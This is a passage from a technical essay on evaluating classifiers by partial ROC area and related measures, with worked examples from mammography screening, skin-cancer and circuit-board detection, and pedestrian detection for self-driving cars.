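Few users could defend an exact cost ratio. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) observe in *Medical Data Mining* that the cost of a decision can typically only be approximated. A range of ratios is more realistic, and it gives a region of operating points instead of a single one. If a miss is as bad as 20 to 100 false alarms, A should run at an FPR between 3.6% and 16%, and B between 1.4% and 7.3%. The same range of cost ratios therefore gives each classifier a different range of FPRs.

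One way to handle this is to fix the thresholds instead of the FPRs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) defines the partial area between two thresholds. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a range of thresholds is equivalent to a range of cost ratios. But the areas cover different parts of the ROC plot for different classifiers, which makes them hard to compare. It is simpler to use an FPR range wide enough for every candidate, here 1.4% to 16%, or to skip the area and compare the costs.

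A curve from a finite test set is a staircase and has no useful slope, so in practice the user calculates the cost at every observed threshold and picks the threshold with the lowest cost. This also works for curves with dents, which can have the right slope at more than one point.

### KDD Cup 2008, a region taken from practice

The first task of the 2008 KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining competition, is a good example of a region based on how people work. Siemens Medical Solutions ran the competition that year, using breast X-rays. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer, with four images per patient. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on the images, of which 623 were malignant, and contestants had to rank the spots.

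The organisers graded the rankings with a free-response ROC (FROC) curve, which plots the share of cancer patients found against the average number of false alarms per image. A patient counts as found once the detector flags any one of her malignant spots. The score was the area under the curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image. With four images per patient, that is about one false alarm for each healthy woman.

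Accounts differ on where these numbers came from. Narasimhan and Agarwal say radiologist surveys supplied the range. Rosset and colleagues, whose team won, say the organisers "surmised" that doctors would be comfortable with that many checks. Either way, the range describes a workload a radiologist can picture, which makes it a much better basis for choosing the region than a round percentage.

Narasimhan and Agarwal convert the range to ordinary FPRs. The 6,848 images contain 101,671 harmless spots, so 0.2 false alarms per image is an FPR of 0.2 × 6,848 / 101,671 = 1.35%, and 0.3 is 2.02%. A reader who saw only "1.35% to 2.02%" could not tell why that range was chosen. The same workload would also correspond to a different FPR if the software marked twice as many spots. For any detector that examines many items per patient, it is therefore worth reporting the region in the user's units as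 well as in FPR.

The choice of unit on the vertical axis also changes which ranking is best. Once one spot on a patient's images is near the top of the list, a second spot from the same patient adds little, because she may already count as found. Rosset and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are accurate and independent, the best order sorts the spots by

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{k-1})\times\frac{p_k}{1-p_k},$$

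where $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots$ are the probabilities of cancer for the spots of one patient. Suppose one patient has spots with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and another patient has a single spot with probability 0.3. The values are 1.0, 0.33 and 0.43, so the 30% spot belongs ahead of the 40% one. An ordinary partial area that counts spots would prefer the opposite order.

Other regions have weaker support. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), which tests whether one language model descends from another, reports the area for FPRs up to 5% because a false accusation can do legal and reputational damage. That is a good reason for a low limit, but it doesn't favour 5% over 2%. *Partial area under ROC curve*, a manual page for the statistics program MedCalc, lists 80–100%, 90–100% and 95–100% as common intervals, and many published regions are probably just round numbers of this kind. Carrington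 and colleagues describe an unusual alternative by Wu and colleagues, who learned the region from doctors' ratings of automatic tumour outlines on 29 images.

### One area, three numbers

Once the region is fixed, there are at least three common ways to report its area. Suppose a curve has an area of 0.03 over FPRs from 0 to 5%.

- The raw area is 0.03. The most it could be is 0.05.
- The average TPR is the raw area divided by the width of the range: 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60.
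- The standardised area, which McClish proposed, rescales the raw area so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The formula for the third is

$$\text{standardised area}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\text{raw area}-\text{guessing}}{\text{perfect}-\text{guessing}}\right).$$

For an FPR range from 0 to β, a guesser's raw area is β²/2 and a perfect detector's is β. With β = 0.05 these are 0.00125 and 0.05, so a detector with a raw area of 0.03 has a standardised area of ½(1 + 0.02875 / 0.04875) = 0.795. Its average TPR over the range is 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, so a reader who took 0.795 for the average TPR would think that the detector finds about four fifths of the positives when it finds three fifths.

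The one advantage of the standardised scale is that people already know that 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, whereas a guesser's average TPR changes with the region. But the standardised number is neither an average TPR nor the chance of a correct ranking, which is one of Carrington and colleagues' objections to it. It also shrinks the differences between detectors, which for small β are about half as large on the standardised scale as in average TPR.

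All three numbers appear in print under the label "pAUC". Narasimhan and Agarwal use it for the average TPR and MedCalc uses it for the raw area, with a separate label for the standardised one. Zhang and colleagues mention in their text that theirs is standardised, but head the columns of their tables "pAUC". For a range from 0 to β, a reader can convert a standardised area $s$ back with

$$\text{average TPR}=\frac{\beta}{2}+(2s-1)\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\right).$$

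The choice of scale can change the impression a result gives. Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring*, built a low-energy detector that listens for faults in machines. On noisy recordings of a toy car, it has a standardised area of 0.6426 for FPRs up to 10%, against 0.5825 for the baseline. These correspond to average TPRs of 0.32 and 0.21. On average over this range, the detector finds about a third of the faults, which is much less than 0.64 suggests, but its lead over the baseline is also larger than the standardised areas suggest. On clean recordings, its standardised area of 0.9785 corresponds to an average TPR of 0.96, so the choice of scale hardly matters for very good detectors.

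Zhang and colleagues' results include a stranger case. LLMmap, one of the older methods they tested, has a standardised area of 0.487 for FPRs up to 5% when the original model has had no instruction training. On the average-TPR scale, 0.487 would mean that LLMmap catches nearly half of the related models. But 0.487 is the lowest value the formula can give for β = 0.05, and it corresponds to a raw area of zero. LLMmap catches no related models in that region, so its TPR at 1% FPR is 0.000. MedCalc's manual gives 0.5 as the minimum, but this holds only for curves that stay above the diagonal. Carrington and colleagues warn that the standardised area can even be negative. This can happen only when the FPR range starts above zero.

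KDD Cup used the raw area. The winning score was 0.0933 and the runner-up's was 0.089, which look like terrible results until one notices that the range is 0.1 wide. They are an average of 93% and 89% of cancer patients found. (The winning entry also used the patient ID numbers, which happened to reveal who was likely to be ill, so 93% is too high for real use.)

The average TPR seems the best default because it can be stated in a sentence, such as "at FPRs up to 5%, the detector finds 60% of positives on average". A paper should give both ends of the range and the formula. It should also give the TPR at β, which takes no extra work and lets the reader see whether TPR rises steeply within the range.

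Average TPRs over different FPR ranges are not comparable, even for the same classifier. Carrington and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict the recurrence of breast cancer. Its average TPR is 0.65 over the first third of the FPR axis, 0.89 over the second and 0.999 over the last. They consider this a defect of the measure, because average TPR rises with FPR whatever the quality of the classifier. But this is a problem only when comparing different ranges, and the usual comparison is between two classifiers over the same range.

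### Objections to the partial area

Inside the region, the partial area has the same fault as the full area, because it gives every FPR equal weight. If a programme will probably run near 4%, there is little reason to give 0.5% the same weight. Narrowing the range helps, and so does a weighted average that gives likelier FPRs more weight. Equal weights are harmless for a range as narrow as KDD Cup's, but not for a range from 0 to 33%.

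The result also depends on where the range ends. Between FPRs of 10% and 30%, B has a higher average TPR than A (0.878 against 0.867). If the range extends to 40%, A is ahead (0.894 against 0.892). Someone who chooses the range after seeing the curves can often make either classifier win. The best protection is to fix the range in advance and also report results for a second range that is wider or narrower. If the winner changes, the curves cross nearby and the user needs to consider the operating point more carefully.

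Glehr, Riquelme and colleagues (2024) deliberately let the data choose the range in *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers*. They try every cut-off of a blood measurement, calculate the ROC area separately for the samples above and below it, adjust for the number of samples and keep the subset with the strongest result. They then calculate the p-value with a permutation test that accounts for this search. In one simulation, 20% of 2,500 ill people and 2% of 2,500 healthy people had raised values. The method kept the samples above a cut-off with an FPR of about 26%, and the ROC area among these samples alone was 0.69.

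This is a sensible way to find a measurement that is informative for some patients, but the wrong way to grade a detector because it picks the range where the detector looks best. The restricted area also leaves out every ill person below the cut-off, about 60% of all ill people in the simulation, whereas a partial area includes them all and so penalises missed cases.

*Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) raises two objections to defining a region by FPR limits alone. The first is that a lower limit on FPR implies that a threshold must produce some minimum number of false positives to be relevant, which sounds absurd. But the lower limit describes what users will do. KDD Cup's organisers expected radiologists to check about one spot per patient anyway, so a stricter threshold would only have left some of those checks unused. The second objection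 is that tests for the same job end up with different minimum acceptable TPRs, because the same FPR limits meet each curve at different heights. This objection is fair, and the two-way partial area addresses it by setting one TPR floor for all the tests.

McClish's head CT curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10% but not over the range below it. These results are consistent because both curves start at (0, 0) and are close together at the far left, so averaging over the range dilutes the difference at 10%. Carrington and colleagues note that McClish offered no clinical interpretation of the result. The interpretation depends on the FPR at which readers would work. If they would always accept an FPR of 10%, the difference there is the one that matters. If they might work anywhere below 10%, the data don't show that either reading method is better.

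### Symmetry and the concordant partial area

Walter (2005) argued, on balance, against the partial area. *The partial area under the summary ROC curve* deals with meta-analysis, where a researcher combines the results of many studies into one summary curve. Walter found that the partial area, unlike the full area, is rather sensitive to differences between the studies, and that it makes tests harder to compare, especially when the observed data determine where the curve is cut. These are problems for summary curves in particular. A developer who tests two classifiers on the same cases, with a range fixed in advance, avoids most of them.

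Walter's third complaint, the unequal treatment of positives and negatives, applies everywhere. Carrington and colleagues share it and propose the concordant partial area as an alternative, which is half the area below the chosen piece of curve plus half the area to its right.

For a range that starts at zero, the formula simplifies. The area to the right of the curve, up to the height TPR(β), consists of the raw partial area and a rectangle of width 1 − β. Therefore

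$$\text{concordant partial area}=\text{raw partial area}+\tfrac12(1-\beta)\,\text{TPR}(\beta).$$

This is why the two measures can disagree. Carrington and colleagues compared the support vector machine with a neural network on breast cancer recurrence data, over FPRs from 0 to 33%. The neural network has the larger raw area (0.216 against 0.213), but the support vector machine has the larger concordant area (0.495 against 0.480). The formula implies that the TPRs at the right-hand edge are about 0.84 for the support vector machine and 0.79 for the neural network. The neural network is therefore slightly better on average over this range, but the concordant area gives most of its weight to the edge, where the support vector machine is better.

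Carrington and colleagues count this in their measure's favour, since the support vector machine also has the larger area under the precision–recall curve. But when β is small, the measure depends almost entirely on the edge. At β = 0.05, the raw area can contribute at most 0.05 and the edge up to 0.475, so the concordant area is little more than half the TPR at one point. A user who wants that TPR can report it directly. The normalised version, which divides by the largest value possible for the chosen piece of curve, is no more stable. On the same data it ranks the neural network first again, at about 0.86 against 0.845.

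The concordant area is useful for finding which part of the curve accounts for a model's lead in full area. When the region is defined by a cap on false alarms, the ordinary partial area is easier to interpret.

### When another measure is better

**TPR at one fixed FPR** is the better choice when the threshold is settled. It needs no explanation, and it doesn't average away a bad result at the point of use. Zhang and colleagues report it alongside the partial area. When they gave all the models the same plain prompts, the best rival had a larger full area than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), but Stemma had a higher TPR at 1% FPR (0.898 against 0.816 for the best rival). The partial area up to 5% FPR also favoured Stemma, but by less (an average TPR of 0.91 against 0.88 after conversion). Someone who will work at 1% FPR should go by the larger gap.

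A single operating point is a weak summary because the FPR rarely stays where the developer set it. Suppose the developer sets a threshold for an FPR of 1%, and in use the scores of harmless cases rise by 0.3 standard deviations. The FPR then doubles to about 2.1%. A partial area measures the detector's performance over a range of nearby FPRs, so it suits cases where the FPR may drift. A TPR at a very low FPR is also noisy because it depends on only a few negatives.

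**The Neyman–Pearson rule** is to maximize TPR without exceeding a given FPR. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best detector under such a limit flags the cases whose data are most likely among positives relative to negatives. To compare existing classifiers by this rule, one compares their TPRs at the limit. The rule is appropriate when the limit is hard, such as one set by a contract or a fixed number of staff, and nobody is willing to say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

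The rule's drawback is that it always uses the whole alarm budget. In the screening programme, which has room for 5,000 alarms, the rule would set B to an FPR of 4.3% instead of the 3.6% that minimises cost. That finds 12 more ill people and adds about 680 false alarms, or 55 for each extra person found. If a miss is only as bad as 50 false alarms, the programme would do slightly better to raise fewer than 5,000 alarms.

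**Expected cost** is the most complete answer if the costs and the share of positives are known, because it uses everything that bears on the decision. It also expresses the difference between classifiers in terms a manager can use, which partial area does not. For example, if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, choosing A over B is equivalent to adding 6,000 false alarms a year. But the result is valid only for those costs and that prevalence, so a classifier's developer can't calculate one figure that applies to every customer.

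**Net benefit** is expected cost in a different unit, and is common in medical research. The user chooses a threshold probability $p$, the lowest chance of disease at which further tests are worthwhile. A threshold of $p$ implies that a miss is as bad as $(1-p)/p$ false alarms. The net benefit per person is

$$\pi\,\text{TPR}-(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, $p$ is 1/51, or about 2%. At their best points, A has a net benefit of 567 per 100,000 people and B has 687. B has the same net benefit as a test that finds 687 of the 1,000 ill people with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everybody has a negative one here, so both classifiers are worth using, which a partial area can't show.

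Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of $p$. This graph, called a decision curve, covers a range of relative harms for the two kinds of error, much as a partial area covers a range of FPRs. The usual calculation flags everyone whose *predicted* probability is above $p$, so a model that ranks people well but exaggerates their risks can have a poor net benefit and a good partial area. Net benefit is the better measure if the clinic will use the predicted risks as they are. If the clinic will set its own threshold on local data, it relies only on the model's ranking, and the partial area is a fair measure.

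Hand's **H measure** suits comparisons made for many users who weigh misses against false alarms differently, where the full area would otherwise be used. A user who knows that misses are 20 to 100 times as bad as false alarms should replace the measure's default weights with weights over that range. The H measure then summarizes much the same information as a decision curve in one number.

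## What does high-recall work such as driving ask of the curve?

A system that detects tumours or people in the road must find nearly all of them, and its false alarm rate matters only once it does. The acceptable region therefore starts at a minimum TPR, and a partial area at low FPRs covers the wrong part of the curve. Selecting by that area can favour the wrong system, as it did with classifier B, which beats A at low FPRs but raises more false alarms at 95% TPR.

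### Measuring from the top of the curve

Jiang, Metz and Nishikawa chose a TPR floor of 0.9 for their index because, as Carrington and colleagues explain, they assumed that finding a cancer matters more than avoiding an unnecessary biopsy.

A simpler measure is the FPR at 95% TPR. The evaluator lowers the threshold until 95% of positives score above it, then reports the share of negatives that also do. For a binormal curve, the FPR at any required TPR is

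$$\text{FPR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR})-a}{b}\right).$$

A detector with $a=3$ and $b=1$ has a full area of 0.983, which looks excellent. This is what it costs to run it at a high TPR:

| TPR required | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25% | 54% |

The last few positives are by far the hardest to detect without false positives. An FPR of 8.8% at 95% TPR doesn't show that a user who needs 99% must flag a quarter of all negatives. Jiang's index includes these stricter thresholds. With a floor of 0.9, the average FPR is about 12%, so the index is 0.88. But it is still an average, and it would be far too optimistic for a user who needs 99.9%. Both measures are useful only if the floor suits the task, and 95% is mostly a convention. It allows one miss in twenty, which nobody would accept for people directly in front of a car.

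### Skin cancer and the area above 80% TPR

In 2024, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) used a recall floor in a skin-cancer contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. ISIC reports 3,400 participants. Earlier ISIC contests used dermoscopy, close-up photographs of single lesions. This one used images of individual spots that software cropped from 3D photographs of the whole body.

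*Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, which reports the results, describes the training data as about 400,000 image tiles, each showing a 15 mm square of skin, from about 1,000 patients. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) released these tiles to the public. According to *ISIC-2024 SLICE-3D*, a project page about later work on the same data, 393 of the tiles show malignant lesions and 400,666 show benign ones.

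The contest score was the area under the ROC curve above a TPR of 80%. This is Jiang's index before dividing by the width of the TPR range, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. The winners scored about 0.173, using outside images and roughly 30,000 synthetic malignant lesions. Dividing their score by 0.2 gives an average specificity of 0.865 over that range, or an average FPR of 13.5%.

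Two different detectors could have that score. The first might have an FPR of 13.5% at every TPR from 80% to 100%. The second might rank 95% of the cancers above every harmless spot and score the other 5% no better than chance, for an area of 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175. At 80% TPR, the first flags about 54 harmless spots per patient and the second flags none, so it helps to report the FPR at the 80% TPR floor next to the area.

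About one spot in a thousand is malignant, so a detector with 80% TPR and 5% FPR would find 314 cancers in the training data and flag about 20,000 harmless spots, or 64 false alarms for each cancer. That is far too many to justify a biopsy of every flagged spot, but it is reasonable for triage, because a dermatologist would look closely at about 20 spots per patient instead of 400.

The area continues from the 80% floor up to 100%, so contestants could not ignore the most difficult lesions, even though that floor seems low for cancer. In a dataset with 393 cancers, the score depends on the 79 that the detector ranks lowest, and ranking the other 314 higher does not improve it.

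### Circuit boards and a floor of 100%

Some manufacturers want to catch every defect. In *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications*, Bougaham and Frénay (2025) worked with a manufacturer of circuit boards for cars and had data on 174 good boards and 174 defective ones. Their training method compares all the defective boards with only the highest-scoring good ones. After training, they set the threshold at the lowest score of any defective training board, so the TPR on the training data is 100%. They then measured both error rates on held-out boards for this method and four other training methods.

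| Training objective | TPR on held-out boards | FPR on held-out boards |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Full area | 90.2% | 17.9% |
| Partial area with a limit on FPR | 93.9% | 9.3% |
| Two-way partial area | 93.0% | 5.8% |
| Bougaham and Frénay's method | 95.6% | 21.7% |

None of the methods kept its 100% recall. Bougaham and Frénay's method missed 4.4% of held-out defects, about 8 of the 174. If the model had not trained on the roughly 139 defective boards used to set the threshold, a new defect would score below all of them about once in 140 times, or 0.7%. The miss rate was about six times that, probably because training on those boards raised their scores. It would be safer to set the threshold on defects the model has not trained on.

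The table also doesn't show which method has the best curve. Compared with the partial-area loss, Bougaham and Frénay's method finds 1.7 more of every 100 defects but rejects 12.4 more of every 100 good boards. On a production line where one board in a thousand is defective, that means about 7,250 extra false alarms for each extra defect found. This may be worthwhile for a part that controls the brakes. But the partial-area model could also find more defects at a lower threshold, and it might do so with fewer extra false alarms. Comparing the two methods' FPRs at the same TPR would show whether it does.

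Bougaham and Frénay add a manual check to catch the remaining misses. An operator inspects every circuit board that scores within a certain distance below the threshold. These make up 4.8% of the boards, and about two in five of them are defective, so the check is a good use of the operator's time. However, the range extends down to the lowest-scoring defect in the held-out data, so it catches all of those defects by construction, and a new defect could score lower and be missed.

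### Counting a car's false alarms

Both kinds of error are dangerous in driving, since a car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, and a car that detects something that isn't there may brake needlessly and surprise the driver behind. The ROC curve is also a poor fit for object detection because its FPR requires a count of negatives. A detector draws boxes around the things it finds, and a street photo contains an unlimited number of possible boxes with no pedestrian in them. Researchers therefore count false positives per image (FPPI), much as the organisers of KDD Cup 2008 did for X-rays.

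A detection normally counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. A second box on the same person counts as a false positive. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians with no matching box, which equals one minus the TPR.

The usual summary of the curve is the log-average miss rate, which *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) describes as an average over a fixed range of false positives. Caltech's pedestrian benchmark, a set of street videos with about 350,000 labelled boxes, made it standard, and TU Delft's EuroCity Persons benchmark uses it too.

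The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose nine FPPI values from 0.01 to 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. For each value, lower the threshold as far as possible without exceeding that FPPI.
3. Record the miss rate at each of the nine thresholds.
4. Average the logarithms of the nine miss rates and undo the logarithm.

With $\text{MR}_i$ for the $i$-th miss rate, the formula is

$$\text{log-average miss rate}=\exp\!\left(\frac19\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln \text{MR}_i\right).$$

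Here are two invented detectors, C and D:

| FPPI | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of C | 30% | 26% | 22% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Miss rate of D | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 3% |

D has a lower log-average miss rate than C, 14.8% against 15.7%. With an ordinary average, C would be better, at 17.1% against 21.0%. The ranking changes because logarithms measure proportional change, so cutting the miss rate from 6% to 3% counts as much as cutting it from 60% to 30%. That suits a safety application, where the last few misses matter a great deal.

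Like the partial area, the log-average miss rate covers only part of the curve, but it samples the false-alarm axis at nine logarithmically spaced points. Four of them are below 0.1 FPPI, so this strict end gets nearly half the weight, compared with a tenth in an ordinary average over the range from 0 to 1.

But the range limits false alarms and sets no minimum recall, although a car's requirements start with recall. It is also only loosely related to real driving. If a camera takes ten images a second, 0.01 FPPI means a false alarm every ten seconds, and 1 FPPI means ten a second. No car could brake for all of them, so other software has to compare successive images and discard false alarms that appear only briefly. Comparing images also helps with misses, since the detector will usually find a pedestrian it missed once a tenth of a second later. It helps much less if the detector misses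 the same person in every image, perhaps because of dark clothing, and a per-image miss rate doesn't distinguish these two cases.

### The pedestrians nearest the car

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the log-average miss rate picks the detector that is best for people close to the car. The standard test on CityPersons, a set of street images from a car's camera, uses only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Published detectors have log-average miss rates of about 9% to 11% on this subset, and 33% to 53% on people who are more hidden.

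Feifel and colleagues counted clearly visible pedestrians as foreground if they were at least 190 pixels tall. This height corresponds to a distance of 22 m, which is what a car at 30 km/h needs for an emergency stop: 12 m for braking, 4 m covered while its computer reacts, and 6 m for a margin and the front of the car. Of the 2,549 pedestrians, only 348 were in the foreground, 1,269 were in the background, and the rest were partly hidden.

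They also divided the false positives by how much they would disturb a car's driving. A box of the wrong size does little harm if it is on a real pedestrian. The last column below counts only ghost detections, which have no pedestrian near them, as false positives, and only foreground pedestrians as misses. Each row is an average over 11 training runs, for 44 detectors in all.

| Detector design | Standard log-average miss rate | Foreground pedestrians, ghosts only |
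|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last place to second, and MDLA-UP-34 drops from second to last. The winner stays the same, but its lead over FPN-ResNet-50 is now within the margin of error. A buyer who relied on the standard score would have rejected FPN-ResNet-50, though it is about as good as the winner for the people most at risk.

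Feifel and colleagues then looked for a threshold for each detector at which it misses nobody in the foreground. Such a threshold exists for 37 of the 44 detectors. The other seven each missed one of the 348 people even at the lowest allowed threshold. The number of ghosts per image at the chosen threshold varied greatly, even between training runs of the same design, and was unrelated to the log-average miss rate. The lowest number, 0.48 ghosts per image, came from a run of FPN-ResNet-50, the design with the worst standard score.

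This happens because the detectors' curves are close together in the middle of the range and far apart at the ends, and the average puts little weight on the end where a detector misses almost nobody. Some of the variation between runs is probably luck, since one pedestrian, the most difficult of the 348, sets the threshold. A floor of 99%, which allows three misses, would give steadier results but would be harder to defend to the public.

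### Weighing misses by danger

Height in pixels is a crude guide to danger because it doesn't measure movement. A person walking into the car's path is in more danger than one standing still on the pavement at the same distance.

Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort objects by whether they could hit the car before it can stop. They assume a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7.5 m/s², so a car at 50 km/h needs about two seconds. Objects fall into three ranks:

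- An object poses an imminent risk if it would collide with the car within the stopping time when both keep their speed and direction.
- It poses a potential risk if a collision is possible when both may accelerate at up to 7.5 m/s² in any direction.
- All other objects form the third rank.

Bansal and colleagues then report recall separately for each rank. In 24 sequences of real driving from Waymo, a self-driving-car company, 952 of 27,973 objects posed a potential risk. A detector that missed all 952 and found everything else would have an ordinary recall of 96.6%. No object posed an imminent risk, so recall for that rank, the most important of the three, could not be calculated. Recordings of normal driving contain few near-crashes, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that simulated scenes are necessary.

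Bansal and colleagues tested three detectors on images of three sizes. Smaller images reduced ordinary recall more than recall for objects with a potential risk, which suggests that a fast detector with small images could be a useful backup. But the two measures used different rules for a match, which may explain part of the difference. For the risk ranks, a box only had to cover 80% of the object, and a box that was much too large still counted. Recall in the risk ranks also ignores false positives, as Bansal and colleagues point out. A detector that reported obstacles everywhere could have perfect recall in every rank, but the car could not drive.

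Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, include both errors. They give each object a weight between 0 and 1 based on its present distance from the car, the closest distance it will reach if both keep their speed and direction, and the time until then. Each of these three numbers $x$ becomes a score of $1-(x/x_{\max})^2$, or 0 if $x$ is above the chosen maximum. The weight combines the three scores:

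$$\kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t).$$

Suppose the maxima are 20 m, 20 m and 8 seconds. An oncoming car 10 m away that will pass within 2 m in 2 seconds has scores of 0.75, 0.99 and 0.94, and a weight of almost 1. A car 18 m ahead and pulling away scores only for its distance, so its weight is 0.19.

Recall and precision then use sums of weights instead of counts. Missing the oncoming car lowers recall about five times as much as missing the one that is pulling away. A nearby false detection lowers precision more than a distant one, because it is more likely to cause needless braking. The area under the resulting precision–recall curve summarizes each detector in one number.

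Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared how well nine detectors found cars in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Two detectors used cameras and seven used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 combinations of the three maxima. The detectors' ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within 0.5 m of the car's true position, and in 1,425 when 4 m was enough.

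These counts make the differences between detectors look larger than they were. A ranking of nine detectors changes whenever two neighbours switch order, and several of these detectors were nearly tied. At the 0.5 m limit, the best detector by the ordinary measure led the runner-up by 0.722 to 0.717. With weights, the runner-up led by 0.7903 to 0.7895, in a combination that Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose because it gave one of the largest changes in ranking. The weights could change the order of closely matched detectors, but the two camera detectors were far behind the lidar ones by either measure.

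The weighted recall also has a flaw. Its numerator adds up the weights the detector estimated for the objects it found, while its denominator adds up the true weights of all objects. Suppose two cars each have a true weight of 0.5. The detector misses one and wrongly places the other so close that it gets a weight of 1. The recall is then 1.0 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 100%, even though the detector missed half the true weight. Using true weights in both places would fix this.

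Another metric, planning KL-divergence, measures how much route-planning software's plan changes when it uses the detector's output instead of perfect information. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared it with the object weights on several hundred moments from nuScenes, some with deliberately added errors. They concluded that both metrics indicate how safe a detector is but give different information, and recommended using them together. The planning metric doesn't require choosing maximum distances and times, but its quality depends on the planner's.

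Weights can also be used in training. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar et al., 2024) modifies a common loss that gives less weight to pedestrians the detector already recognises with confidence. The modified loss makes this reduction smaller for pedestrians in danger. If the detector gives a pedestrian a probability of 70%, the loss is 3.3 times as large for someone in the greatest danger as for someone in none. On nuScenes, two detectors trained this way missed fewer endangered pedestrians without performing worse on others.

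### Error budgets for doubtful detections

A developer can also set a limit on one kind of error in advance and then minimise the other kind. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) does this with a filter on the detector's output. The detector estimates its uncertainty about each box and its label, and the filter discards the most uncertain detections.

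The ROC curve here describes the filter, so a "positive" is a false detection. The TPR is the share of false detections that the filter discards, and the FPR is the share of correct detections that it discards by mistake. The user can set either of two budgets:

- Lose at most 5% of correct detections, and discard as many false ones as possible.
- Discard at least 95% of false detections, and lose as few correct ones as possible. The share lost is exactly the FPR at 95% TPR.

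Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested the first budget on three sets of driving images. The filter discarded about 72% of false detections on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA, a collection of unusual scenes. Their main claim is that the method improves failure recognition by 36–60% over conventional approaches, though these figures appear to be percentage points. Without their corrections to the uncertainty estimates, the filter discarded at most 15% of false detections on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K.

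The filter therefore removes false detections but also discards up to 5% of correct ones. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues note that discarding detections can only lower recall. On KITTI this is a bad trade because the detector makes few false detections. For every 1,000 correct detections, the filter removes perhaps 15 to 25 false ones, depending on how strict the matching rule is, and 50 correct ones. By the slope rule, that is worthwhile only if a false detection is at least two or three times as harmful as a missed object, which is hard to believe for a car. On BDD100K, the filter removes more than 100 false detections for the same loss of 50 correct ones.

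A smaller budget is safer but makes the filter less effective. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues kept 98% of correct detections instead of 95%, the filter caught only about half as many false ones. They mention 1% as a limit that safety rules might set for undetected objects. The budget also counts all correct detections equally, so the 5% lost could be distant parked cars or people crossing the road. Danger weights would work well here because a developer could then let the filter discard distant detections but almost none within the car's stopping distance.

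## How much data does a narrow region need?

If a test set has 1,000 negatives, the partial area for β = 0.01 uses only the ten highest-scoring negatives, and each has a tenth of the weight.

The ten highest-scoring negatives are also the cases most likely to be mislabelled. At classifier A's threshold for an FPR of 1%, 37% of positives score high enough to raise an alarm. If ten of the 1,000 "negatives" are really positives, about four of them will score above that threshold, where only about ten negatives are expected. The same ten errors would barely change the full area. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring negatives by hand therefore takes little work and is worth doing before reporting a partial area for a narrow region.

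### The size of the sampling error

The TPR at a fixed FPR has two sources of error. The positives are a sample, and so are the negatives that set the threshold. With $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m}+(\text{slope of the ROC curve})^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n}} .$$

Suppose a test of classifier A uses 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the measured TPR at 1% FPR equals the true value of 37%. Sampling 200 positives gives this TPR a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The threshold is set so that 1% of the sampled negatives exceed it, and its true FPR has a standard error of about 0.31 points. A's ROC curve has a slope of 14 there, so this error becomes 4.5 points of TPR. The combined standard error is 5.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of 26% to 48%.

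The partial area has the same two sources of error:

$$\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{m}+\frac{\text{Var}(W)}{n}} .$$

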